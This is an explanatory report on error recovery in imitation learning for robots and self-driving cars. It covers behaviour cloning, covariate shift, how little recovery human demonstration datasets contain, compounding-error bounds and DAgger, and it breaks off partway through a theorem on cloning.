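# Error recovery in imitation learning and the use of human override

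## Learning to act by copying an expert

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a machine, called the learner, picks up a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert is usually a person but sometimes a computer program that already does the job well. Engineers use these methods when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as rules. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list self-driving vehicles, helicopter flight, game playing and text generation by language models among the uses.

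The main alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. An imitation learner gets no reward and need not experiment. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, consider this an advantage because a good reward formula is hard to write and trial and error with a real machine can be costly or unsafe. Unlike a reinforcement learner, however, a learner that only studies recordings gets no practice in the situations that its own mistakes produce.

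### A car that learns to keep its lane

A car can learn to stay in its lane by copying a human driver. Around 1990, Pomerleau described an early example in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The system, ALVINN, was a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the camera's images and the person's steering. The network could then steer alone at up to 20 miles per hour, and separately trained copies handled a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

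The car's state at any instant includes its place in the lane, its heading and speed, the bend of the road ahead and the grip of the surface. The network receives only an observation, here a single camera image that ALVINN shrank to 30 by 32 pixels. An observation can omit things that matter. A single still image doesn't show speed, for instance, so engineers sometimes add earlier images. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains the difference between state and observation, then treats the observation as the full state to simplify the notation. This report uses "situation" for both when the distinction doesn't matter.

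A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. ALVINN's policy was a network with 960 inputs (one for each pixel), five units in the middle and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered towards the centre of the peak in output activity. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the strengths of its connections, and each adjustment gives a slightly different policy. Many policies produce probabilities instead of a single action, and Santana writes $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy is the special case that always picks the same action in the same state, and it is easier to think about for steering.

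While the person drives, a computer stores each observation together with the steering direction the person chose at that moment. One such recording, from start to finish, is a demonstration:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$$

A driver already uses the car's own controls. With a robot arm, the expert commonly uses teleoperation, which means operating the robot through a joystick, keyboard or similar device while the computer records the commands. Gammelli and colleagues mention that a human body can make movements the robot cannot. Teleoperation avoids this problem because the operator moves the robot through its own motors, so the robot can in principle repeat the same movements.

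### The training objective

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from these recordings and, according to Foster and colleagues, the dominant one when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. It treats them as questions with known answers, an approach called supervised learning. Gammelli and colleagues describe four steps. Engineers collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (today almost always a neural network), choose a loss function that measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and adjust the parameters to make the loss small.

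Before the last step, training usually splits the demonstrations into separate pairs of situation and action and shuffles the pairs, which discards their order. The image from second 40 becomes a separate example, and it no longer matters that it came after the image from second 39.

In words, the objective is to make the average mismatch between the policy's action and the expert's action as small as possible, where the average runs over the situations the expert was in. As a formula, following Santana with slightly simpler notation:

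$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p_E}\big[\,\ell(a, \pi_\theta(s))\,\big] \;\approx\; \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(a_j, \pi_\theta(s_j))$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the action the network gives in situation $s$, and $p_E$ is the distribution of situations and actions that the expert's own driving produces. Nobody can compute an average over all the driving an expert might do, so the right-hand side replaces it with an average over the $M$ recorded pairs.

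The loss $\ell$ depends on the kind of action. For a steering angle, the usual choice is the squared difference. Suppose that at three moments the driver steered 0, 2 and −1 degrees, and the network would have steered 1, 2 and −3. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, so the average loss is about 1.67. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this step many times on small batches of pairs. If the only possible actions are left, straight and right, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the driver's choice. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent, and about 2.3 if it was 10 per cent.

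After training, the driver lets go of the wheel and the policy steers on its own. One such run is called a rollout, and the number of steps in the task is the horizon. Pomerleau's networks drove stretches of up to half a mile and could process 25 images a second. At the van's top speed, half a mile takes 90 seconds, so a rollout of that length would contain about 2,250 steering decisions, each based on an image that depends on the decisions before it.

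Foster and colleagues measure the car's success over a whole rollout. They write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward over the rollout, and the learner's aim is to make the shortfall $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_\theta)$ small, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the learner's. The learner never observes that reward. Instead, it minimises its disagreement with the driver at each moment, on the stretches of road and in the positions where the driver happened to be.

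### Situations the expert never entered

The training loss is an average over the situations the expert recorded, so a situation the expert never entered doesn't affect it. Two networks can steer identically on every recorded image but differ on an image taken with the right-hand wheels on the verge, where one steers back towards the lane and the other holds the wheel straight and carries on into the ditch. Their training losses are equal, so the objective doesn't favour the first network. Which one an engineer gets depends on how the network happens to generalise from the middle of the lane to its edge.

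Pomerleau anticipated this problem. A person who drives well keeps to the centre of the road, so the network would "never be presented with situations where it must recover from misalignment errors". It would sometimes drift when driving on its own, and had to be able to recover. The version of ALVINN that drove well after five minutes of training had therefore also trained on artificially altered images.

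Researchers usually check a trained network by measuring its loss on recordings held back from training. This check does not expose the gap, because those recordings come from the same driver, in the middle of the same lane. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, show that this loss can be a poor guide to how well a policy performs. They built simulated robot tasks with computer-generated demonstrations that share several properties of human ones, including very narrow recorded paths. On the two tasks where they followed training over time, the loss on held-out demonstrations reached its lowest point and then kept rising, while the success rate of the rollouts generally did not fall. The policy at the point of lowest loss succeeded substantially less often than the policy at the end of training. The squared error of the actions tracked success better but still went flat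 while success was improving. Park and Levine leave the cause open, but one of their guesses is that a policy that has nearly memorised its demonstrations stays closer to a recorded path.

The technical name for the underlying problem is covariate shift. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input, and in machine learning generally the term means that the inputs in training have a different distribution from the inputs in use. For a policy the inputs are situations. If $d_E(s)$ is how often situation $s$ comes up when the expert acts, and $d_\pi(s)$ is how often it comes up when the learner acts, then covariate shift in behaviour cloning is the case

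$$d_\pi(s) \neq d_E(s).$$

Under covariate shift, the right action in each situation stays the same, but how often each situation occurs changes. A car at the edge of the lane should still steer back, as the expert would have done, but the learner's car is there more often. In many applications the shift comes from outside, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and the images look different. Here the learner's own actions cause it. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) also uses the term for recordings that misrepresent the expert's own mix of situations, such as a set made mostly on straight roads by someone who also drives plenty of bends. Correcting that sampling fault would not remove the first problem, because even a perfectly representative sample of good driving would include no examples of driving on the verge.

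A learner can leave the expert's path for many reasons. Santana notes that the network may be too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, the demonstrations are finite, the environment is partly random, sensors are noisy and commands arrive late. Demonstrators also overshoot turns and hesitate. A learner with a low average loss can therefore still make mistakes during a rollout, and over thousands of steps even a rare mistake is likely to occur. One mistake can then lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes, which is called compounding error.

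### How engineers train robots today

Engineers still use ALVINN's recipe, on a far larger scale. Park and Levine say that modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on behaviour cloning and other imitation learning. The typical policy is now a vision-language-action model. To build one, engineers take a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text, and train it further on robot recordings until it can turn camera images and an instruction such as "peel vegetables" into motor commands.

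The recordings are mostly teleoperated demonstrations, and there are many of them. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which a simulated robot does household chores, had 200 teleoperated demonstrations for each of 100 tasks, about 1,950 hours in all. The horizons are long, with an average demonstration lasting nearly six minutes and containing more than 10,000 video frames. The paper's single vision-language-action model, trained on all 100 tasks, earned an average score of 0.392, where 1 means that every condition of the task holds at the end and partial success earns a fraction.

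Copying an expert is no longer the only option, at least in simulation. On 14 of the tasks, Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, control the robot through software tools. It averaged 0.639, while their learned policy averaged 0.108. They chose those tasks because the agent had already beaten the policy on them in trials, so the gap doesn't show how the two approaches compare overall.

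Most of these policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions $(a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+k-1})$ computed from the single observation $o_t$, rather than one action at a time. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before moving to the policy's next prediction. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, find some form of chunking in virtually every leading robot policy. Chunking raises success rates, though researchers are still working out why. In π0.7, a model with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence, a chunk has 50 steps, of which the robot carries out 15 or 25. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, run most of their robots at 50 steps a second, so those robots act on each chunk for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If a cup slips in that time, the robot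 does not respond to the slip until the next chunk.

Training data also increasingly include more than clean expert demonstrations. To train π0.7, Ai and colleagues add failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations, rollouts of earlier models and recordings of people stepping in during a rollout. They label the quality of attempts and the segments that contain mistakes. They call this a significant departure from the classic recipe. A version of π0.7 trained without the rollouts from earlier evaluations did worse on every task in the comparison. But some of those rollouts came from policies that reinforcement learning had already made very good, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from training on mistakes.

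Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, use the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. Suppose the gripper closes and misses the cup. In a clean set of demonstrations, the gripper always closes on the cup and then lifts it. The robot now sees a closed gripper with the cup still on the table, which no recording contains, so the demonstrations don't show it what to do next. It may open the gripper and try again, or it may continue through the carrying and washing movements without the cup. The car with two wheels on the verge is in the same position, unless a person is there to override the policy by taking the wheel, which engineers also call a takeover or an intervention.

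## Why skilled demonstrations contain so little recovery

Suppose a person is operating a robot when its gripper misses a cup. They can open the gripper, raise it above the cup again and repeat the grasp, or they can slide the half-closed gripper sideways until it catches the handle and lift from there. Both are error recovery, which means any behaviour that starts after a mistake and gets the task back on course. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train robots on recordings of human takeovers, gives the two manoeuvres separate names.

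A recovery segment is a stretch of action that returns from a mistake to an earlier, familiar situation, so that the robot can try the step again. A correction segment is a stretch of action that completes the current step directly. The formal version looks only at where the stretch ends. A person takes over at step $t$ and acts for $k$ steps. Write $\mathcal{D}_{0:t}$ for the range of situations that full demonstrations pass through up to step $t$, and $\mathcal{D}_{t+1:H}$ for the range they pass through from then until the horizon $H$. Then

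$$\text{recovery: } s_{t+k} \in \mathcal{D}_{0:t} \qquad\qquad \text{correction: } s_{t+k} \in \mathcal{D}_{t+1:H}$$

The stretch that brings the gripper back above the cup is a recovery segment, because demonstrations pass through that situation before the grasp. The stretch that ends with the cup in the air is a correction segment, because that situation comes after the grasp.

The formula does not test for a mistake. Hu and colleagues don't need such a test, because the takeover marks the moment when someone thought the robot was going wrong. Nobody takes over in an ordinary demonstration, so the formula alone would label every normal grasp a correction segment. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,178 simulated scenarios built from the failures of trained robot models, provides a test. It counts a change as a failure if the robot's own action caused it,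 the task is still unfinished, continuing the current plan would not finish it, and some other course of action still could. A change that leaves the plan workable counts as normal variation.

### Hard cases

A driver on a straight road constantly makes slight adjustments to the wheel. This is ordinary driving, because the car stays in familiar positions and the driver's plan still works. Steering back from the verge is error recovery, but it's hard to say whether it is the sort called recovery or the sort called correction. The centre of the lane looks much the same 20 metres ahead as 20 metres back, so the car ends up in a situation typical of both earlier and later driving. This distinction suits tasks with separate steps, such as washing a cup, better than lane keeping.

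A second try at a grasp usually contains a recovery segment, in which the operator opens the gripper and lifts it clear, and a correction segment, in which the operator closes it on the cup and raises the cup. An operator who slides the gripper sideways instead produces only a correction segment. An annotator who only counts retries would record the same number for both operators.

Whether putting an object down to start again counts as recovery depends on the reason. If the cup sits crooked in the gripper and won't fit under the tap, setting it down restores an earlier situation, and the movement is a recovery segment. If the operator always meant to set the cup down and pick it up by the handle, the same movement is part of the plan. A video may not show which it was. If the cup tips over as the gripper lets go, the robot has to stand it up before trying again. Liu and colleagues place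 this extra step at the third of their four levels of difficulty, above repeating an action and adapting it, and below clearing away another object that now blocks the task.

In a near miss, the gripper brushes the cup, which rocks and settles. This isn't a failure under Liu and colleagues' test, since the plan still works. But Hu and colleagues have their operators step in when failure looks imminent, so backing the gripper away from a rocking cup could begin a recovery segment. Two careful annotators could therefore report different amounts of recovery in the same recordings.

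### Pomerleau's statement of the problem

Pomerleau ran into this problem when he switched ALVINN from training on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes to learning from a real driver. The driver kept to the centre of the road and so never showed the network how to return to it.

Pomerleau described a second difficulty. If the driver finished the session on a long straight stretch, the network would see so many similar images that it would forget how to take bends. He traced both difficulties to one requirement, that the training data must represent the whole task the network has to learn. A network that sometimes strays must learn to drive from off-centre positions, which the person's own driving did not include. Shifted and rotated copies of the real images supplied those positions.

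### Why the recordings leave recovery out

Skilled demonstrations contain little recovery partly because skilled operators make few mistakes. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) studies how the mix of operators affects behaviour cloning. In *Square*, a robot task in which an operator picks up a nut and puts it in place, each of two "better" operators had to grasp the nut again in only 1 of 50 demonstrations. A learner trained on one of these operators' demonstrations would have a single example of what to do after a bad grasp.

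People make far more mistakes when the task is delicate and the controls are awkward. *FOMI* (2026), a comparison of devices for recording demonstrations, includes a task in which operators pick up a breakable chip. Using GELLO, a teleoperation device with a handle that controls the gripper, three operators succeeded 58 times and failed 70 times. With a virtual-reality controller, they succeeded twice and failed 92 times. Attempts like these would contain many mistakes, but *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, reports that most datasets strongly favor successful expert runs and that their makers frequently discard failures and near-failures or label them only coarsely.

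Software now discards some of the data. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) describes SCIZOR, a tool that prunes low-value moments from recordings, partly by predicting how much progress the robot is making. Backing away from a missed cup moves the robot further from finishing the task, so a filter of this type could cut the recovery segment out of an otherwise good demonstration.

Operators also work under rules that favour clean runs. In the *FOMI* trials, an attempt that needed more than two retries counted as a failure, so a successful recording could include two at most. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* gives operators feedback on the quality of each episode while they are still recording. Both are sensible ways to teach the task, but they reward operators for avoiding the situations in which a learner would see recovery.

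People tend to continue with a step even after an error. Hu and colleagues studied takeovers in a simulated assembly task where operators were not told to back up first. The recordings contained three to ten times as many frames of correction as of recovery. Recovery segments can therefore be scarce even in recordings of people taking over specifically to get a robot out of trouble.

The hardest cause to remove is that a learner makes mistakes that human demonstrators rarely make. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on its left. A human driver would hardly make that mistake, so recordings of human mistakes wouldn't show how to recover from it. Among the models that Liu and colleagues tested, those that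 could not recover tended to repeat the failed action, often making the situation worse.

A technique that works for a person can also fail for the robot that copies it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. A person operating the robot may manage this, while the trained robot lets the spoon slip. Because the spoon didn't slip during the demonstration, the robot has no example of how to recover.

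Some researchers respond by recording mistakes on purpose. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) includes drops and misses followed by retries in the training data for two grasping tasks, to encourage the robot to try again. In the dataset from *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), 4,545 of the 5,202 recordings are failures. People operated the robot in 4,995 of the recordings, and a trained policy operated it in the other 207. Hu and colleagues object that the failures people stage may not resemble those a policy would produce. The ALVINN ditch example makes this objection plausible, but Hu and colleagues did not compare a policy trained on staged failures with one trained on its own failures.

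Deliberate recording is also slow. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the work that each example takes: someone sets up a failure, checks that it is valid, steers the robot out of it and resets the equipment. The effort may still be worthwhile, because more clean data did not teach the robot to recover in the paper's tests on four tabletop tasks. A policy trained on 50 clean robot demonstrations per task succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs from a normal start and in none from a failure. Adding 300 recordings per task of people doing the job successfully with their own hands raised success from a normal start to 45 per cent, but success from a failure stayed at zero.

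### Counts of recovery in robot datasets

The most direct count comes from a 1 per cent sample of DROID (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024), a large collection of robot-arm recordings made in everyday settings. Hu and colleagues found at least one recovery segment in 3.68 per cent of the sampled episodes and at least one correction segment in 16.58 per cent.

DROID has about 76,000 episodes, so the sample would have been about 760, and 28 and 126 episodes out of 760 give exactly those percentages. With a sample that size, chance alone would make the recovery figure uncertain by only a percentage point or two. The labelling is a bigger worry, because neither the paper nor the *RaC* project page explains who or what labelled the episodes, or by what rule. The formal definition would not have been enough, because it begins with a takeover and DROID's demonstrations have none. Someone had to decide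 what counted as a mistake, and the hard cases above show how much that depends on judgment.

How rare recovery is also depends on whether it includes corrections. Recovery segments alone appear in about one episode in 27. With corrections included, error recovery appears in at least 16.58 per cent of episodes (about one in six), and in as many as 20.26 per cent (about one in five) if no episode contains both.

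The share of episodes that contain recovery, however, overstates how much recovery there is in the training data. A 20-second episode counts in full even if only three seconds of it are a retry. If every episode in DROID lasted 20 seconds and every recovery lasted three, recovery would make up about 0.55 per cent of the training pairs.

The nut task gives a second set of counts, with 50 demonstrations from each operator. The figures again change with the event.

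| Event in the demonstration | Two "better" operators | Two "worse" operators |
|---|---|---|
| Operator grasps the nut again | 2% and 2% | 20% and 18% |
| Operator loses the nut, then grasps it again | 0% and 2% | 8% and 6% |
| Interrupted run | 12% and 6% | 48% and 28% |

The result depends about as much on who the operator is as on which event is counted. A single percentage for "human demonstrations" therefore means little without a description of the operators.

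The count can also depend on what happens after the recovery. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots directly, follows 12,163 failed actions and counts a recovery even if the episode later fails. Liu and colleagues count a success only if the robot finishes the whole task. If a robot misses the cup, picks it up on the second try and then drops it at the sink, that would count as a recovery in *AgentRoboCritic* but not as a success for Liu and colleagues.

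### Would less skilled demonstrators solve the problem?

Recording beginners is the obvious way to capture more recovery if experts make too few mistakes. In the nut task, recordings of the "worse" operators do contain more recovery, since these operators grasped again about ten times as often as the "better" ones.

Demonstrations that contain recoveries also contain the mistakes that made them necessary. Before each second grasp, the operator guides the gripper to the wrong place. Behaviour cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, so the policy learns to copy the poor approach along with the retreat from it. It also learns to copy slow and hesitant movements. In a companion task with a can, policies trained only on data from the "worse" operators took longer to get from grasp to success than those trained only on data from the "better" ones, according to *The Relative Value of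 Demonstration Data*.

Someone has to find the mistakes before an engineer can cut them out and keep the recoveries. Chen and colleagues warn that manual filtering is slow and error-prone, and that even experts can struggle to tell which demonstrations are unreliable. Sagheb and Losey (2025) add in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* that re-recording may be impossible when the data come from remote users. Their method, Counter-BC, keeps all the recordings and tries to infer what the demonstrators meant to do.

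The method starts from the assumption that a person means to show an ideal action $a^{*}$ but actually gives $a = a^{*} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is an error. Around each demonstrated action it draws a set of nearby actions that the person might have intended:

$$C(s,a) = \{\,a' : \lVert a' - a \rVert \le \Delta\,\}$$

Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)}\ \sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} -\,\tilde{\pi}_\theta(a' \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$$

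where $\tilde{\pi}_\theta$ is the policy's own set of probabilities, rescaled to add up to one within $C(s,a)$. This loss is small when the policy confidently picks an action inside the set, and it doesn't matter which one. Suppose three people in nearly the same situation move a joystick by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\Delta$ is 0.4. An answer of 0.3 lies inside all three sets, so the network can settle on it for all of them. Ordinary cloning would keep pulling the network towards three different answers. With $\Delta = 0$ the method becomes ordinary cloning. With a very large $\Delta$ the policy can drift so far from the demonstrations that it does worse than ordinary cloning.

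Sagheb and Losey recruited 20 students, told them to do their best and accepted that they would make mistakes. The students steered a simulated car across an intersection, balanced a pole on a simulated cart and drove a simulated racing car. They then played air hockey for two minutes each, using a joystick to control a real robot arm, and sometimes missed the puck. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings and trained each method on random samples from the pool. They also used 300 existing demonstrations in which six operators of varying skill moved a can into a bin.

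When trained on the human recordings, Counter-BC beat ordinary behaviour cloning by 10 per cent on the intersection task, 39 per cent on the pole task and 21 per cent on the can task. In the car race it beat ordinary cloning by 2,370 per cent, or about 25 times the score, which suggests that ordinary cloning made little progress round the track. In the air-hockey test, each method went through 50 rounds of training, using between 10 and 160 seconds of play. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary cloning and two other methods designed for flawed demonstrations, and it took less time per hit.

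These results are good evidence that ordinary people's flawed recordings can train a useful policy. They are much weaker evidence about recovery, because Sagheb and Losey measured overall performance, not what the robot did after a miss. The method's assumption also fits some errors better than others. A player who narrowly misses the puck was close to the right action, so the intended one probably lies inside the set. An operator who backs away from a missed cup does so deliberately, and no movement close to backing away would be a better way to press forward.

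When some demonstrators retreat and others push on, the loss favours a single confident choice. Sagheb and Losey acknowledge a similar limit: a robot that has seen people pass an obstacle on both sides will probably learn only one of them. Counter-BC also changes only the actions attached to recorded situations and adds no new situations. A beginner who strays onto the verge gives the learner some useful examples of driving there. But ALVINN swerved because the ditch was on the other side, and no beginner would have shown it how to stop swerving.

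## How small errors grow when recovery is missing

When a learner has no examples of recovery, its mistakes often don't stay rare and separate. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains why, using a simplified version of Pomerleau's experiment. A person drives a car round a track in a video game, and a learning program fits a policy that turns each screenshot into a steering angle. The policy predicts the person's steering well, but when it drives, it averages three or four failures a lap.

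Bagnell rules out two ordinary explanations. The policy was a simple linear formula, but a linear formula is good enough for this track. It hadn't merely memorised its recordings either, because its error on held-out recordings was close to its error in training. More recordings of the same kind never solved the problem. Bagnell's explanation is that one mistake leads to the next:

1. The learner sometimes errs, even in situations like those in the recordings.
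2. An error can take it into a situation that the recordings don't cover.
3. In an unfamiliar situation, it errs more often.
4. A rollout therefore contains more errors than the learner's error rate on the expert's data would suggest.

Whether a learner's error changes what comes next depends on the task. If a robot sorting parcels on a conveyor belt puts one in the wrong bin, the next parcel looks the same as it would have otherwise. But a steering error changes every later camera image until someone corrects it.

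Whether the learner errs more in unfamiliar situations depends on how it generalises, and the racing game provides some evidence. Bagnell compared ordinary cloning with DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right action for situations the learner itself has reached. With the same number of expert examples as cloning, DAgger quickly reduced failures to nearly zero per lap because its examples covered those situations.

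### One hundred steps in a lane

Suppose a car has to stay in its lane for 100 steps, and at each step in the lane the learner has a 1 per cent chance of steering out of it. The expert's recordings contain only driving in the lane, so a test on them would show an error rate of 1 per cent.

Now suppose that the learner never steers back. The chance that it has left the lane by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, so the expected number of steps outside the lane is

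$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37.2.$$

Runs vary widely around the average. About 37 per cent never leave the lane, and those that do spend an average of 59 steps outside it.

A second learner has the same 1 per cent chance of leaving the lane, but it always returns after three steps outside. It spends about 2.9 steps outside on average. A test on the expert's recordings would give both learners the same score.

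| Steps in the run | Expected steps outside, no recovery | Expected steps outside, recovery in 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 302.8 | 11.7 |

When a car can recover from its errors, doubling the length of the run doubles the time it spends outside the lane. When it can't recover, going from 50 steps to 100 more than triples that time. The growth slows in long runs only because almost every car has already left the lane.

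Better accuracy would also help, but the improvement would have to be large. If the learner that never steers back cut its chance of leaving the lane from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would still spend 4.9 of 100 steps outside, more than the learner that errs ten times as often but recovers.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) generalized this reasoning into a theorem about any task in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) reproduces their proof, which can be simplified to a few lines.

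Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at step $t$ when the expert has chosen all earlier actions, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the horizon $H$. A perfect test on expert recordings would measure the error rate $\epsilon$.

Imagine that the learner and the expert start in the same place and have the same luck with everything outside their control. Their runs are identical until the learner's first mistake. The probability that this mistake has happened by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, which is at most $H\epsilon$. After the first mistake, assume the worst, which is that the learner loses the whole reward of 1 at every step. Adding up the losses over the run gives

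$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \;\le\; H \cdot H\epsilon \;=\; H^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ counts the chances to make a first mistake. The other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil.

In the lane example, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ steps outside the lane, which is useless because the whole drive is only 100 steps long. The bound is more informative when mistakes are rarer. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, it is 1 step, and the true number of steps outside the lane is about 0.5.

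Bagnell recommends reading $H$ as the number of steps over which one mistake can spread. Suppose a robot packs 100 boxes in a shift, takes ten steps per box and starts each box afresh. Counting the shift as one run of 1,000 steps gives a bound of $1{,}000{,}000\,\epsilon$, while counting it as 100 runs of ten steps gives $10{,}000\,\epsilon$.

No general argument can rule out errors growing with the square of the sequence length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If it errs 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous item, their formula gives up to about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 when it uses its own predictions instead.

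### Recoverability

The quadratic bound assumes that everything after the first mistake goes wrong. To do better, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell measure how much a single mistake has to cost. Let $Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ to the end if the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the expert drives from then on. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter as

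$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a,\,h}\Big[\,Q_h^{\pi_E}\big(s, \pi_E(s)\big) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\Big]_{+}$$

where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. In words, $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if an expert takes over straight afterwards. A small $\mu$ means that the task is highly recoverable. If the car earns 1 for each step in its lane, and a good driver loses three steps by getting back, $\mu$ is 3. If the car can fall into a ditch, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$.

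The bound that uses $\mu$ comes from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Start with a run in which the expert makes every decision. Then let the learner make the first decision and the expert the rest, then let the learner make the first two, and so on until the learner makes them all. Each change hands over one more decision, after which the expert finishes the run, so it costs at most $\mu$, and only when the learner's action differs from the expert's. Adding up the changes gives

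$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \mu H \epsilon'.$$

Unlike the earlier $\epsilon$, the error rate $\epsilon'$ measures how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the situations the learner reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.

$\mu$ describes what the expert could do, and the learner may not be able to do the same. In the earlier example, the learner leaves the lane and never comes back. An expert could have returned from any of those positions in three steps, so $\mu$ is still 3. But the learner disagrees with the expert at about 37 per cent of its steps, so the bound is $3 \times 100 \times 0.37$, or about 112. If the learner could steer back as the expert does, the disagreement would fall to about 1 per cent and the bound to 3.

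A learner can only achieve a low $\epsilon'$ reliably if its training data include the situations it reaches, and DAgger supplies those. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu H$, at least one of the policies trained along the way satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \mu H \epsilon_N + \text{a constant},$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the single policy that best fits the expert's answers across all $N$ rounds. This version assumes unlimited practice runs in each round and a loss function with a convenient mathematical shape. With a limited number of runs, the proof needs a number of rounds that grows with $\mu^2H^2$.

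The guarantee covers only the best policy in the series, which may not be the last. It also guarantees little if $\epsilon_N$ is large, which happens when no available policy can match the expert both in the middle of the lane and on the verge. As Bagnell describes the result, either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the policies performs well.

### Situations with no way back

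Some mistakes can't be undone. If the robot drops the cup and it shatters, no later skill will get it washed. Liu and colleagues' test for a failure, described earlier, leaves out such mistakes, though they can be the most harmful ones when a learner acts alone.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) analyses a small example. A run begins with one choice that leads to one of two absorbing states, meaning states that the run can never leave. The expert picks the better one 90 per cent of the time, and a cloned policy picks it 85 per cent of the time. The example has no fixed horizon and instead uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The gap between the two policies is

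$$\frac{\gamma}{10(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's expected total is 79.2 and the learner's is 69.3. The loss of 9.9 comes entirely from the opening choice, which makes up 1 per cent of the expert's discounted time.

Recordings of recovery would not reduce this loss, because recovery is impossible. The learner has to make a better first choice, or someone has to step in before it chooses. For the same reason, the bound for interactive learning becomes quadratic again as $\mu$ approaches $H$, and guarantees no improvement in how the loss grows with the horizon.

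### The case that cloning is enough

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive learning. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with $H^2$, while interactive methods can work with a number that grows with $H$. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that this gap disappears under ordinary-looking assumptions.

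They assume that the set of policies the learner can choose from, written $\Pi$, contains the expert's own policy. Training uses the logarithmic loss, the usual one for choices such as left, straight and right. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number $R$. If the expert is also deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, cloning from $n$ demonstrations gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

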